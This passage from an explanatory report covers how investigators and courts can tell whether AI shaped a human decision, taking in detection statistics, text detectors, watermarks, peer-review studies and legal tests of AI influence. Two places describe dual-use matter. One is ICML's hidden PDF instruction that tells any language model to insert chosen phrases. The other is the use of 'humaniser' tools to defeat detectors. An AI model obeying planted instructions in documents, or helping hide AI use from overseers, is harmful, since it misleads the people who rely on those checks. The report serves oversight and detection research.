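The extra features improved accuracy only slightly. Before the final tuning, a picture with only the points and heights gave 82.3% accuracy. Adding all the extra layers raised this to 82.7%, and adding the order of moves raised it to 83.6%. Most of the signal was therefore in where people had searched and what they had found there. The extra layers helped mainly on landscapes with one peak, where detection was harder. Gurney and King, two of the researchers, suggest in *How to Detect (Unauthorized) AI Assistance in Tactical Decision-Making* (2025)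 that people searching simple landscapes alone often behaved much as the AI did.

The 86.6% figure comes from data in which exactly half of the searches were assisted. If the network were wrong equally often about assisted and unassisted searches, it would flag more than 13,000 of the 99,900 unassisted people in the earlier example, along with 87 of the 100 assisted ones. Fewer than 1 in 150 flagged people would have had help. Gurney and King propose the method for detecting unauthorised AI use in military planning, where these false positives would be a serious obstacle if such use is rare.

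The study also tested only one helper, and a network trained on simulated annealing may fail to detect help from a language model. The study appears to have split the data randomly by search rather than by person, so the network may have been trained and tested on different searches by the same people. This could make its accuracy look higher than it would be for new people.

The network also received every setting that a person had tried, which is far more information than the outcome and letter that a benefits decision usually leaves. It detected AI involvement, and it may have done so by recognising the algorithm instead of any change in how people searched, because the assisted searches included the helper's own choices. Its accuracy does not show which people would have chosen a different final setting without the helper.

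### Decisions with no best move

An agency could try to apply the chess method to its benefits officers. It would run an AI on 200 of an officer's past claims and compare its recommendations with her decisions. Suppose that unaided officers agree with the AI on 80% of such claims. An unaided officer would then match it 160 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. If she matched it 180 times, her z-score would be about 3.5, which only about 1 in 5,000 unaided officers would reach by chance.

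The score makes chance an unlikely explanation for her agreement with the AI, but it doesn't show why she agreed. She may have used the AI, known the rules better than her colleagues, had easier claims, or learned from a manager who judges cases as the AI does. In chess, the rating accounts for skill, and the engine accounts for how hard each position was. Benefits officers have no rating, and nobody has used millions of earlier decisions to measure how hard each claim is.

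It is also unclear which AI to compare her with. Strong chess engines mostly agree about good moves, but the choice of engine affected the result in the Shevchenko case. Regan warns that an engine often changes its preferred move while it calculates, so an accuser who counts a match with any of those moves will find too many matches. Language models differ more on questions of judgement, and one model may give different answers when the wording of the question changes. If an investigator tries five models, and each has an independent 40% chance of recommending refusal, the chance that at least one does so is 92%.

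Choosing a comparison group is also difficult because people learn from AI. Keren cites a large study of the board game Go, which found that professionals made better and more novel decisions after superhuman programs appeared. A player who has studied with such a program may choose the same move it would without consulting it. An officer who has learned from AI summaries may likewise decide as the AI would. If the agency compares her with officors from before it introduced AI, she will look assisted even when she works alone. If it compares her with current colleagues, some of them may be using AI too, which would make her use harder to detect.

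A person's decision can match what an AI would have chosen without any AI influence, simply because both are sound. If a claimant plainly qualifies, a competent officer and a competent AI will both grant the claim. As AI systems improve, they should agree more often with careful people who never use them, so agreement on sound decisions will be weaker evidence of AI influence. Detectors of AI-written text make a similar comparison, but they can draw on hundreds of word choices per page, while a refusal is a single choice between two options.

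### Asking the chatbot again

A claimant who suspects that a chatbot decided his case may paste the facts into one and find that it also recommends refusal. He is applying the same method to a single decision, with no comparison group. Suppose that 95% of officers who used the chatbot would match its answer, and that 80% of unaided officers would too. If there was a 30% chance beforehand that this officer had used it, the match raises that only to about 34%.

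The new answer may also differ from the one the officer would have received, because the company may have updated the model, or the officer may have asked a different question or described the facts differently. In the £97 lottery described earlier, ChatGPT's answer to a direct question was far from its usual advice in conversation, so anyone who tried to reconstruct that advice by asking again would have been badly wrong. A chatbot may also agree with a conclusion the question implies, so a claimant who mentions the refusal makes a match more likely.

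A shared mistake is much better evidence of AI use than a shared conclusion. Suppose the chatbot misreads a date in the file, and the officer's letter contains the same wrong date. If 20% of assisted letters would repeat that mistake, but only 1 in 1,000 unaided letters would contain it, the match raises an initial 30% chance of AI use to about 99%. The investigator would first have to check that the wrong date doesn't appear in the file, where the officer and the chatbot could both have found it. Even then, the date would be evidence that AI output reached the letter, but not that it changed the decision, since the officer might have refused the claim anyway.

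## Text detectors, watermarks and content credentials

The wording of a refusal letter may carry traces of an AI. Investigators can run the letter through a statistical detector, test it for a watermark, check the file for signed credentials, or look at a record of how the officer typed it.

These tools give evidence about where the text came from, which may differ from where the decision came from. A perfect detector would flag a letter that a chatbot wrote for an officer who had decided on her own. It would clear a letter that an officer wrote herself after following a chatbot's advice to refuse.

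### How detectors score a text

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Many open-source detectors use these probabilities to measure how predictable a text is. For a text of $n$ words, the usual measure is

$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to word $i$. If every word had a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so a low perplexity suggests AI. A detector called Binoculars divides the perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another, which allows for subjects that are hard to predict.

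This signal can fail badly with recent models. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had AI models rewrite news items, press releases and speeches from American federal agencies. When Binoculars and a similar detector, Fast-DetectGPT, compared a random rewrite by a 2026 model with a random original, they rated the rewrite as more machine-like less than 40% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers had told the models to write in an exaggerated AI style, so ordinary chatbot prose might give different results. The originals also date from 2026, and agency staff may have used AI for some of them.

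Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are trained on large collections of human text and AI-written counterparts. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested both on peer reviews. They took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had several language models, including GPT-5, produce versions with different amounts of AI involvement. The table shows how often each detector labelled the result "AI" rather than "mixed" or "human".

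| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| By a person alone | 0% | 1.0% |
| By a person, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| By AI, expanding a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| By AI, from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The detectors are very good at recognising AI wording, but they labelled about nine in ten of the reviews in the third row "AI", even though the main judgements in those reviews came from a person. The label therefore can't distinguish a reviewer who let the AI judge the paper from one who judged it personally and had the AI write the review.

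The 3% figure for polished text depends on how the models were told to polish it. Saha and colleagues told them to preserve the content and structure. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a model to improve the prose of published abstracts and make at least some changes. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the untouched abstracts from 2013–15.

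Paraphrasing can defeat detectors, and companies sell "humanisers" that rewrite AI text for this purpose. After Karr and colleagues used one called Undetectable AI, both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI-written abstracts. Saha and colleagues used the same company's tool on AI-written reviews, and Pangram still labelled 93% of them "AI" or "mixed". The abstracts were shorter, and the tool may have improved between the two tests. Either way, an error rate measured on one kind of text doesn't reliably predict the error rate on another.

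Humanisers can also damage the text. Wang and colleagues found that each of 11 commercial humanisers altered or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most changes were to quoted phrases, but an officer who humanised her letter might still end up with a wrong date in it.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A detector looks for habits that a model happens to have, whereas a watermark is a pattern that the model's developer adds on purpose. In a well-known scheme, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. The division changes at every word, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the green words and calculate

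$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$

where $T$ is the number of words, $G$ is the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. This is the same kind of score as in the chess test.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a letter has 200 words. A person without the key would use about 100 green words, give or take seven. If the letter has 140, $z$ is 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million letters. If the officer's paraphrasing then removes half the excess, 120 green words remain and $z$ falls to 2.8, which about 1 in 430 unmarked letters would reach. A 50-word extract from the original letter, with the same proportion of green words, would also score only 2.8.

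A watermark reveals only text from models that apply it, and only to someone who has the key or a checking tool. People who run an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Standard phrases, which fill official letters, are also hard to mark because the model has few alternatives to choose from.

### Signed credentials and drafting records

Content credentials record a file's origin and edit history. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a camera or an AI image generator makes a file, it attaches a record of the tool and the edits, along with a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

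The signature on a content credential proves who vouched for the record, but it doesn't prove that the record is true. Credentials are also easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy them and many websites strip them from uploaded files. A missing credential is therefore not evidence that a person made the content. Some companies add an invisible watermark that links a stripped file back to its record. Credentials do little for ordinary text, because people copy and paste it without the file.

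Credentials can sometimes help establish what a person saw. If a voter's phone contains a video whose credentials name an AI generator, and the phone's history shows that she played it before voting, then she saw AI-made content. These records don't show whether the video changed her vote.

Records of the writing process give more direct evidence about the decision than the finished text does. A word processor's revision history can show whether someone wrote a letter sentence by sentence or pasted it in as a single 220-word block. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities never punish a student on a detector score alone, and that they also consider drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the student's own explanation. But someone can retype a chatbot's answer from another screen, and a drafting record starts only when the person begins to write, when they may have already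 made the decision.

### Marking duties in late 2026

The European Union postponed the AI Act's logging duties, but the Act's marking duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market. Article 50 requires suppliers of generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This disclosure duty does not cover a refusal letter to one claimant, because the letter is not published to inform the public.

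Since 1 September 2025, China has required visible labels on much AI-generated content, and hidden labels in the file data. California's AI Transparency Act, which takes effect on 2 August 2026, requires large suppliers to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, but not in text.

All three sets of rules apply to content, so none requires a mark on a decision that someone reached with an AI's help but wrote up without it.

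### A share of many reviews, or a verdict on one

Academic peer review is a useful test case because each review contains written comments and a decision, usually a score. ICLR, the conference that tested AI feedback on reviews, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

Researchers can estimate the share of AI-written reviews from vocabulary. Let $h$ be how often a word appears in human reviews, $a$ how often it appears in AI reviews, and $w$ how often it appears in the batch under study. The estimated share of AI reviews is

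$\alpha = \frac{w - h}{a - h}$

Suppose a word appears in 2% of human-written reviews and 12% of AI-written ones. If 4% of a batch of 10,000 reviews contain it, an estimated 20% of the batch is AI-written, give or take about four percentage points. But a single review containing the word has only a 60% chance of being AI-written, and 88% of the AI-written reviews don't contain it. Chance errors about individual reviews largely cancel out over thousands of them, but not when someone is accused of using AI on the basis of one review.

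This method combines many words, which makes both the estimated share and the individual verdicts more accurate, but many people's reviews still look like AI ones. Saha and colleagues generated 45 AI reviews of each paper and measured how closely other reviews resembled them. Similarity rose steadily with the amount of AI involvement, but the groups overlapped so much that a classifier using these scores wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of purely human reviews.

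Analysing more reviews doesn't remove systematic errors. The estimated share will still be wrong if people start using words typical of AI in their own writing, or use models whose vocabulary differs from the reference texts. Texts written before ChatGPT help with part of this problem, because any flag on them is presumably a false alarm. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, measured how often GPTZero flagged ICLR reviews from that period and subtracted that rate from the 2024 figure. They did not correct for the AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed, so their estimate is a minimum.

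*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a vocabulary-based estimate by Liang and colleagues for four conferences. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applies Liang's method to later reviews, and the company behind Pangram analysed ICLR 2026. The table compares the results.

| Reviews | Estimated share | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 and three 2023 conferences | 6.5% to 16.9% | Text that AI had substantially modified |
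| ICLR 2024 | at least 15.8% | Reviews written with AI assistance |
| ICLR 2025 | 27% | Reviews with an estimated AI share above 15% of the text |
| ICLR 2026 | 21% | Fully AI-generated reviews |

The definitions differ, so the drop from 27% to 21% doesn't show that AI use fell. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports the 21% as 15,899 of 75,800 reviews. Probably very few of these were purely human, since Pangram reports that its model labelled no human-written review from 2022 as fully AI-generated. But Saha and colleagues object that the count probably includes many reviews in which AI expanded a person's own points. So probably fewer than 21% of reviewers handed over the whole task, though more than 21% probably used AI in some way.

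*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that bans AI. The detector GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants before ChatGPT's release and from 56% in 2025. The earlier figure shows roughly how often the detector gives false alarms, so they can explain very little of the rise.

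Isley and colleagues also found that AI text can affect a decision even when the person making it never used AI. After adjusting for about 400 applicant characteristics, they estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. In a separate test, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Unrecorded differences between applicants could still explain part of the gap in admissions.

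### Hidden instructions in papers

In 2026 ICML, the conference that randomised its rules on AI use, caught individual reviewers using language models by adding its own watermark to the papers. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, 2025) had introduced the method. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review.

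The chance of picking a particular pair of phrases is less than one in ten billion. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review among all those written under the ban on AI. They also checked each flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. A confirmed match is far stronger evidence about a single review than any detector score, because the organisers chose the phrases in advance and a person would have almost no reason to use them.

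They found 795 such reviews by 506 people, who had all agreed not to use AI. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, who had to review in order to submit their own work.

The method misses a lot of AI use. Most of the models tested followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction, delete the phrases or write the review in their own words. The trick was also public for almost the entire review period. The flagged reviews were about 1% of all reviews, whereas in the anonymous survey described earlier, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model.

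A matching pair of phrases establishes involvement (the model processed the paper) and uptake (its words reached the review). It doesn't show who chose the score. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly made no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The matching phrases were enough to enforce a rule that banned any use of AI, but they would not be enough to enforce a rule that banned letting the AI decide.

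### Scores and acceptances

Russo Latona and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted reviews affect which papers are accepted. They matched papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers that had none. The matched papers covered similar topics and had the same number of reviews and the same scores on all but one review. For example, they might match a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted review to a paper that people had scored 6, 5 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if they were borderline.

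The matching accounts for the paper's quality but not for differences between reviewers. Lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, and might have given the same generous scores without it.

The randomised trial at ICML 2026 avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues found that acceptance rates under its two policies differed by only half a percentage point. The share of reviews in which a detector found AI wording was about 15 percentage points higher under the permissive policy. If each paper had four reviews, that is 0.6 more AI-worded reviews per paper. At the larger estimate of 3.1 points per AI-worded review, the acceptance rates should have differed by about two points. The trial therefore gives little support to that estimate, though chance error could account for the gap.

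Sharma and colleagues compared AI-aided and human reviews of the same ICLR papers. For papers written without detectable AI help, the AI-aided scores were about 0.24 points higher on a ten-point scale, and weak papers received most of the leniency. When the researchers had GPT-4o write whole reviews, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, on average 1.6 points above the human scores for papers without detectable AI help. So most reviewers who used AI probably did not just copy its score. But the average can't show what each one did, because the same 0.24-point difference would result if 15% of them copied the AI's score and the rest ignored it.

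In meta-reviews, where a senior reviewer summarises the other reviews and recommends a decision, AI wording is weaker evidence that AI shaped the decision. Sharma and colleagues found substantial AI wording in 49% of meta-reviews at ICLR 2025. Among papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the meta-review was AI-aided. But when GPT-4o read the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting only 19% of them, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. The senior reviewers who used AI were therefore not just adopting verdicts like GPT-4o's. They may have decided first and used AI to write up their decisions, although a different model or prompt might have recommended accepting more papers.

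Scores in AI-written reviews also predict acceptance less well than scores in human-written ones. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both kinds of review. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores ranked the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the scores from AI-written reviews did so about 71% of the time. Senior reviewers may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written, or the scores in those reviews may have tracked paper quality less closely.

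Another machine learning conference, NeurIPS, designed an experiment that records reviewers' full exchanges with a language model as well as their final reviews. According to NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, volunteers review papers under different conditions, some with open-ended access to the model and some with more structured guidance on using it. The senior reviewers who assess the reviews don't know which condition each one came from.

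## How much influence the law requires

The reviewers ICML caught had broken a rule against any AI use, so the organisers never had to decide how much the AI had changed. Most laws on AI and decisions allow AI use and apply only above some level of influence. Depending on the law, the test is whether the decision would have been different without the AI, how heavily a person relied on it, or whether the person had the authority, time and information to disagree.

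| Law | Key words | Status in December 2026 | Mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | a decision people "would not have otherwise taken" | In force since February 2025 | Whether the decision changed |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | In force since 2018 | Reliance, since a 2023 ruling |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement" | In force since February 2026 | The human's role |
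| New York City Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Enforced since July 2023 | Reliance |
| California privacy regulations | "substantially replace" | Apply from 1 January 2027 | The human's role |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | "materially influence" | Applies from 1 January 2027 | A mixture of all three |

### Manipulation that changes a decision

The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems is the closest of these to a test of counterfactual influence. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

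The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. They also draw on EU consumer law, which considers how a practice affects an average consumer. A regulator could therefore probably rely on a randomised experiment instead of having to prove what one particular person would have done otherwise.

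The bookshop chatbot that hid its intent would meet part of this test, because it was deceptive and shoppers chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict. But an unwanted book is not a significant harm, so the ban would probably not apply. It might apply if the same chatbot steered people towards ruinous loans.

The AI Act has a second, lower test for systems in high-risk fields such as recruitment. A system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate them. A tool that ranks job applicants this way is therefore high-risk no matter how little recruiters rely on it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for these systems to December 2027.

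### A score that counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Read literally, the article would let a company avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every result.

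The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the agency. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose how it weighted the information used to calculate it. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it and refused people with a low score "in almost all cases". If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it.

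The evidence that met this test was how often lenders' decisions agreed with the score, which the German court had found as a fact. The judges did not consider how many of the same people lenders would have refused without the score. So a score can count as the decision even if it changes few outcomes, for example because lenders would have noticed the same unpaid debts themselves. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling to mean that the involvement of bank staff made no difference because they followed the scores almost every time.

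The ruling sets no minimum rate. It also relies partly on there being three parties, which created the gap in explanation. It is less clear how the ruling applies to an employer that runs its own ranking tool, since that employer can be asked to explain the ranking directly.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the same credit score is a decision when one lender treats it as decisive, but not when another treats it as one factor among several. This creates a practical difficulty for the credit agency, which has to inform people before it processes their data and may not know then how its customers will use the score. The article suggests treating all credit scores as decisions.

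The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. A draft compromise between member states dropped them, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a digital-rights group that saw the changes as weakening the article.

### Human involvement in Britain and California

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations. If the human involvement was not meaningful, the person affected can get information about the decision, respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

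California's regulations are more specific. They cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who understands the output well enough to use it, examines it together with the other relevant evidence, and has the power to decide differently. Training records, a list of the documents the reviewer opened and a written power to overrule the tool would help a business prove this. If it does, the rules do not apply, even if the reviewer agreed with the tool every time.

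### Weighing the AI against other factors

New York City's law requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of certain hiring and promotion tools and to tell candidates about the tools. Under the city's rules, the law applies only when the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

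The official weights in an employer's written scoring scheme are the obvious evidence, but they can differ from real influence. Suppose an AI score counts for 30% of the total and an interview for 70%. The law may not apply, because the AI score does not have the largest weight. But if interviewers give nearly everyone the same mark, the AI score determines who gets the job.

Colorado has changed its test twice in three years, counting the draft rules. Its 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a system only had to assist a decision and be capable of altering it to meet that test. The law never took effect. Holland & Knight (2026) report that an AI developer sued in April 2026 and that the US Justice Department joined the challenge. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals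 and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) identifies the developer as xAI and adds that the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement.

The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions in fields such as employment, lending, health care and public benefits. An AI output "materially influences" a decision if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and also affects the outcome. Lawyers disagree about whether this test is stricter than the old one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the threshold may be lower, while the law firm ZwillGen calls the new test somewhat narrower. Both readings have some basis, because a more-than-trivial factor can be smaller than a substantial one, but the output must now actually affect the decision, where previously it was enough that it could have.

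In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two ways to interpret "de minimis". Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, any factor that was not substantial is de minimis, and an AI output may count as de minimis if other factors played a significantly larger role. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the October draft adopts Standard 2. The draft rules restore the words "substantial factor", which the legislature had removed. The rules were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October.

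The Colorado law also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. If a tool's summary of a benefits claim left out a hospital letter, the law would probably not cover the tool, even if the omission determined the outcome of the claim.

### One manager under different tests

Suppose a hiring manager uses an AI to screen 1,000 job applicants. The AI ranks them and recommends interviewing the top 200 and rejecting the other 800. She follows its recommendation nine times in ten, interviewing 140 of the 200 and rejecting 760 of the 800. One of those 760 complains.

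The table applies the tests to two versions of the facts, as if the hiring had happened in each place. In the first, she reads every CV after seeing the ranking, and a trial with the ranking hidden shows that she would have rejected only 30% of the low-ranked applicants without it. In the second, she opens no CVs, but the trial shows that she would have rejected 80% of the low-ranked applicants if she had read their CVs herself.

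| Test | Reads every CV, would reject 30% unaided | Reads none, would reject 80% unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking more likely than not changed this rejection | Met (at least 68%) | Not met (at most 21%) |
| SCHUFA, if another company supplies the ranking | Probably met | Probably met |
| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Probably not met | Probably met |
| California: no human involvement | Not met, if she understands the ranking and can overrule it | Met |
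| New York City: assists or replaces | Met if the ranking has the most weight | Met |
| Colorado: materially influences | Presumed, but the employer could probably rebut it | Presumed, and hard to rebut |

The percentages in the first row come from the bounds on the probability of necessity. They lead to nearly the opposite conclusion from the tests of the human's role. In the first version, the applicant probably missed out on an interview because of the AI, yet California's rules would treat the decision as human. In the second, he probably wouldn't have gotten an interview even without the AI, but nobody read his application.

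For SCHUFA, the relevant figure is 95%, the share of low-ranked applicants she rejected, rather than nine in ten, because the court considered what happened to people with a bad score. 95% is arguably "almost all cases". The AI Act's ban on manipulation would not apply to either version, since an ordinary ranking is not a manipulative technique. The ban might apply if the software displayed false warnings about low-ranked applicants to get them rejected.

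### Who has to prove it

In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant has to prove the case. The rejected applicant can't easily do that, because the employer holds the ranking, the logs and the other applications.

Data protection law moves some of this burden to the organisation that controls the personal data, which must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law's basic principles, as the CJEU repeated in SCHUFA. An employer that relies on human review should therefore have records of it. An applicant who wants compensation still has to show that a breach caused some damage.

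Colorado's draft rules go further by presuming material influence. In the August version, the presumption applies if the AI produced something like a score, ranking or recommendation about the person, the decision-maker saw it or received information the AI had screened, and the decision was consistent with it. The presumption would cover the manager's 760 rejections of low-ranked applicants, but not her 60 rejections of high-ranked applicants, which went against the AI's advice. The applicant could not use the presumption to sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the act.

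Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", since it covers a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. Agreement alone is indeed weak evidence of influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce better evidence, and only the employer can record reviewers' first judgments or hide the ranking from some of its staff.

The draft is weaker on the evidence that rebuts the presumption. Standard 1 listed an independent judgment recorded before the decision-maker saw the AI's output, which is close to direct evidence of what she would have decided alone. Standard 2 instead lists a review of substantial other information, an outcome consistent with that information, and the authority and knowledge to decide. All of these could be true of a manager who changed her mind because of the ranking. Crenshaw reports that the October draft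 also accepts other evidence from the time of the decision, so an employer could still submit judgments recorded before seeing the AI's output, but would not have to.

The privacy group EPIC criticised the draft as too lenient. Its lawyer testified at the October hearing that many of the rules would let organisations continue to avoid responsibility.

### Is a doubled risk enough?

If a court does require proof that the AI changed the decision, the claimant may have only group statistics. Courts have faced this problem for decades in cases about drugs and toxic substances. In 1995 a US federal appeals court considered whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. It held that statistical proof had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. If $R$ is the rate with the exposure divided by the rate without it, the lower limit on the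 probability of necessity is

$1 - \frac{1}{R}$

This is 33% when $R$ is 1.5, exactly 50% when it is 2, and 67% when it is 3, so "more likely than not" means $R > 2$. In the second version of the manager's case, $R$ is 95% divided by 80%, or about 1.19, which gives 16%.

The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* in 1997. The *Daubert* court accepted that the rule would deny compensation to some people whom a drug had injured. But it thought that paying everyone the drug might have affected would also be unfair, because the drug had not harmed most of them.

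One objection to the rule is that the formula gives only a minimum, so an $R$ of 1.5 doesn't prove that the AI probably made no difference.

The rule is also all or nothing. If a ranking caused 45 of every 100 rejections, none of the applicants would win on statistics alone, and if it caused 55, all would. Courts could avoid this by awarding each applicant a share of the loss equal to the probability that the ranking caused the rejection, but employers would then pay something to many people whom the AI had not affected.

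In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to require proof that an employer had doubled a worker's risk of disease. The worker had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Her work had raised her risk by only 18%, but the court held her employer liable because scientists could not determine which exposure had caused the disease. That reasoning would suit AI influence, which is just as hard to trace in one person. However, the rule is a narrow exception, and a rejected applicant could not count on it.

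Several of the judges also doubted that statistics alone should prove what happened to one individual, even when the risk had more than doubled. Whether they should may depend on how closely the group studied resembles the person. A trial on this manager's own decisions is much better evidence about her than a laboratory average. A doubled rate in such a trial is a reasonable basis for finding influence, unless something specific to the applicant suggests otherwise. A smaller increase does not settle whether the AI influenced the decision.

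### The case for testing the process

Tests of the human's role don't require these calculations. An employer can plan for them, and a regulator can use training records, access logs and job descriptions to check whether they are met. Industry groups argued for this approach in Colorado. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted an exemption where a qualified human meaningfully considers the output. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, wanted one for general-purpose tools where a human keeps full authority over the decision.

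These tests also protect a person's interest in having a human consider their case, which the but-for test does not. An applicant whose CV nobody opened has a reasonable complaint even if a careful reader would also have rejected him.

The main objection to these tests is that people can meet them without exercising real judgment. In the hiring experiment described earlier, participants had the access and authority to read every résumé and choose whomever they liked, but the AI's preference still strongly shaped their shortlists. They might have failed California's requirement to understand the output, since they were not necessarily trained recruiters. A minimum reading time would be just as easy to satisfy, because a manager can leave a résumé open for two minutes while doing something else.

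Colorado's act defines human review more strictly, but the definition applies only when someone asks for reconsideration after an adverse decision, and only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the output's limitations, and "not default to the system output". Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with the authority to override, which leaves out the hardest requirements.

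It is difficult to prove that a reviewer doesn't default to the AI. A low override rate doesn't show whether they do, and a legal test based on overrides would encourage token overrides. Colorado's presumption already creates some of this incentive because it does not apply when the decision contradicts the AI. An employer could avoid the presumption in some cases by disagreeing with the AI at random, which would not help applicants.

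A test with planted errors is harder to fake. A manager who corrects nearly all the errors gives her employer good evidence that she reads the applications and is willing to disagree. None of the six laws explicitly requires such a test, but an employer could offer the result as evidence under any that depend on the human's role.

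## Official decisions traced to AI after the fact

Employers can test in advance how their managers use an AI, but most investigators start after the decision and have to work with whatever records survive. In the best-documented case so far, lawyers used a court's power to demand evidence and found sentences written by a chatbot in the spreadsheets used in cancelling more than 1,400 grants. Other cases came to light through a freedom-of-information request, a journalistic investigation and the discovery that an AI had invented a football match.

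### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and documentaries. In early April 2025, holders of more than 1,400 of its grants received near-identical letters ending over $100 million in funding. The letters cited the President's agenda and "fiscal priorities". They gave no project-specific reasons and did not mention AI, so even a perfect text detector would not have helped the recipients.

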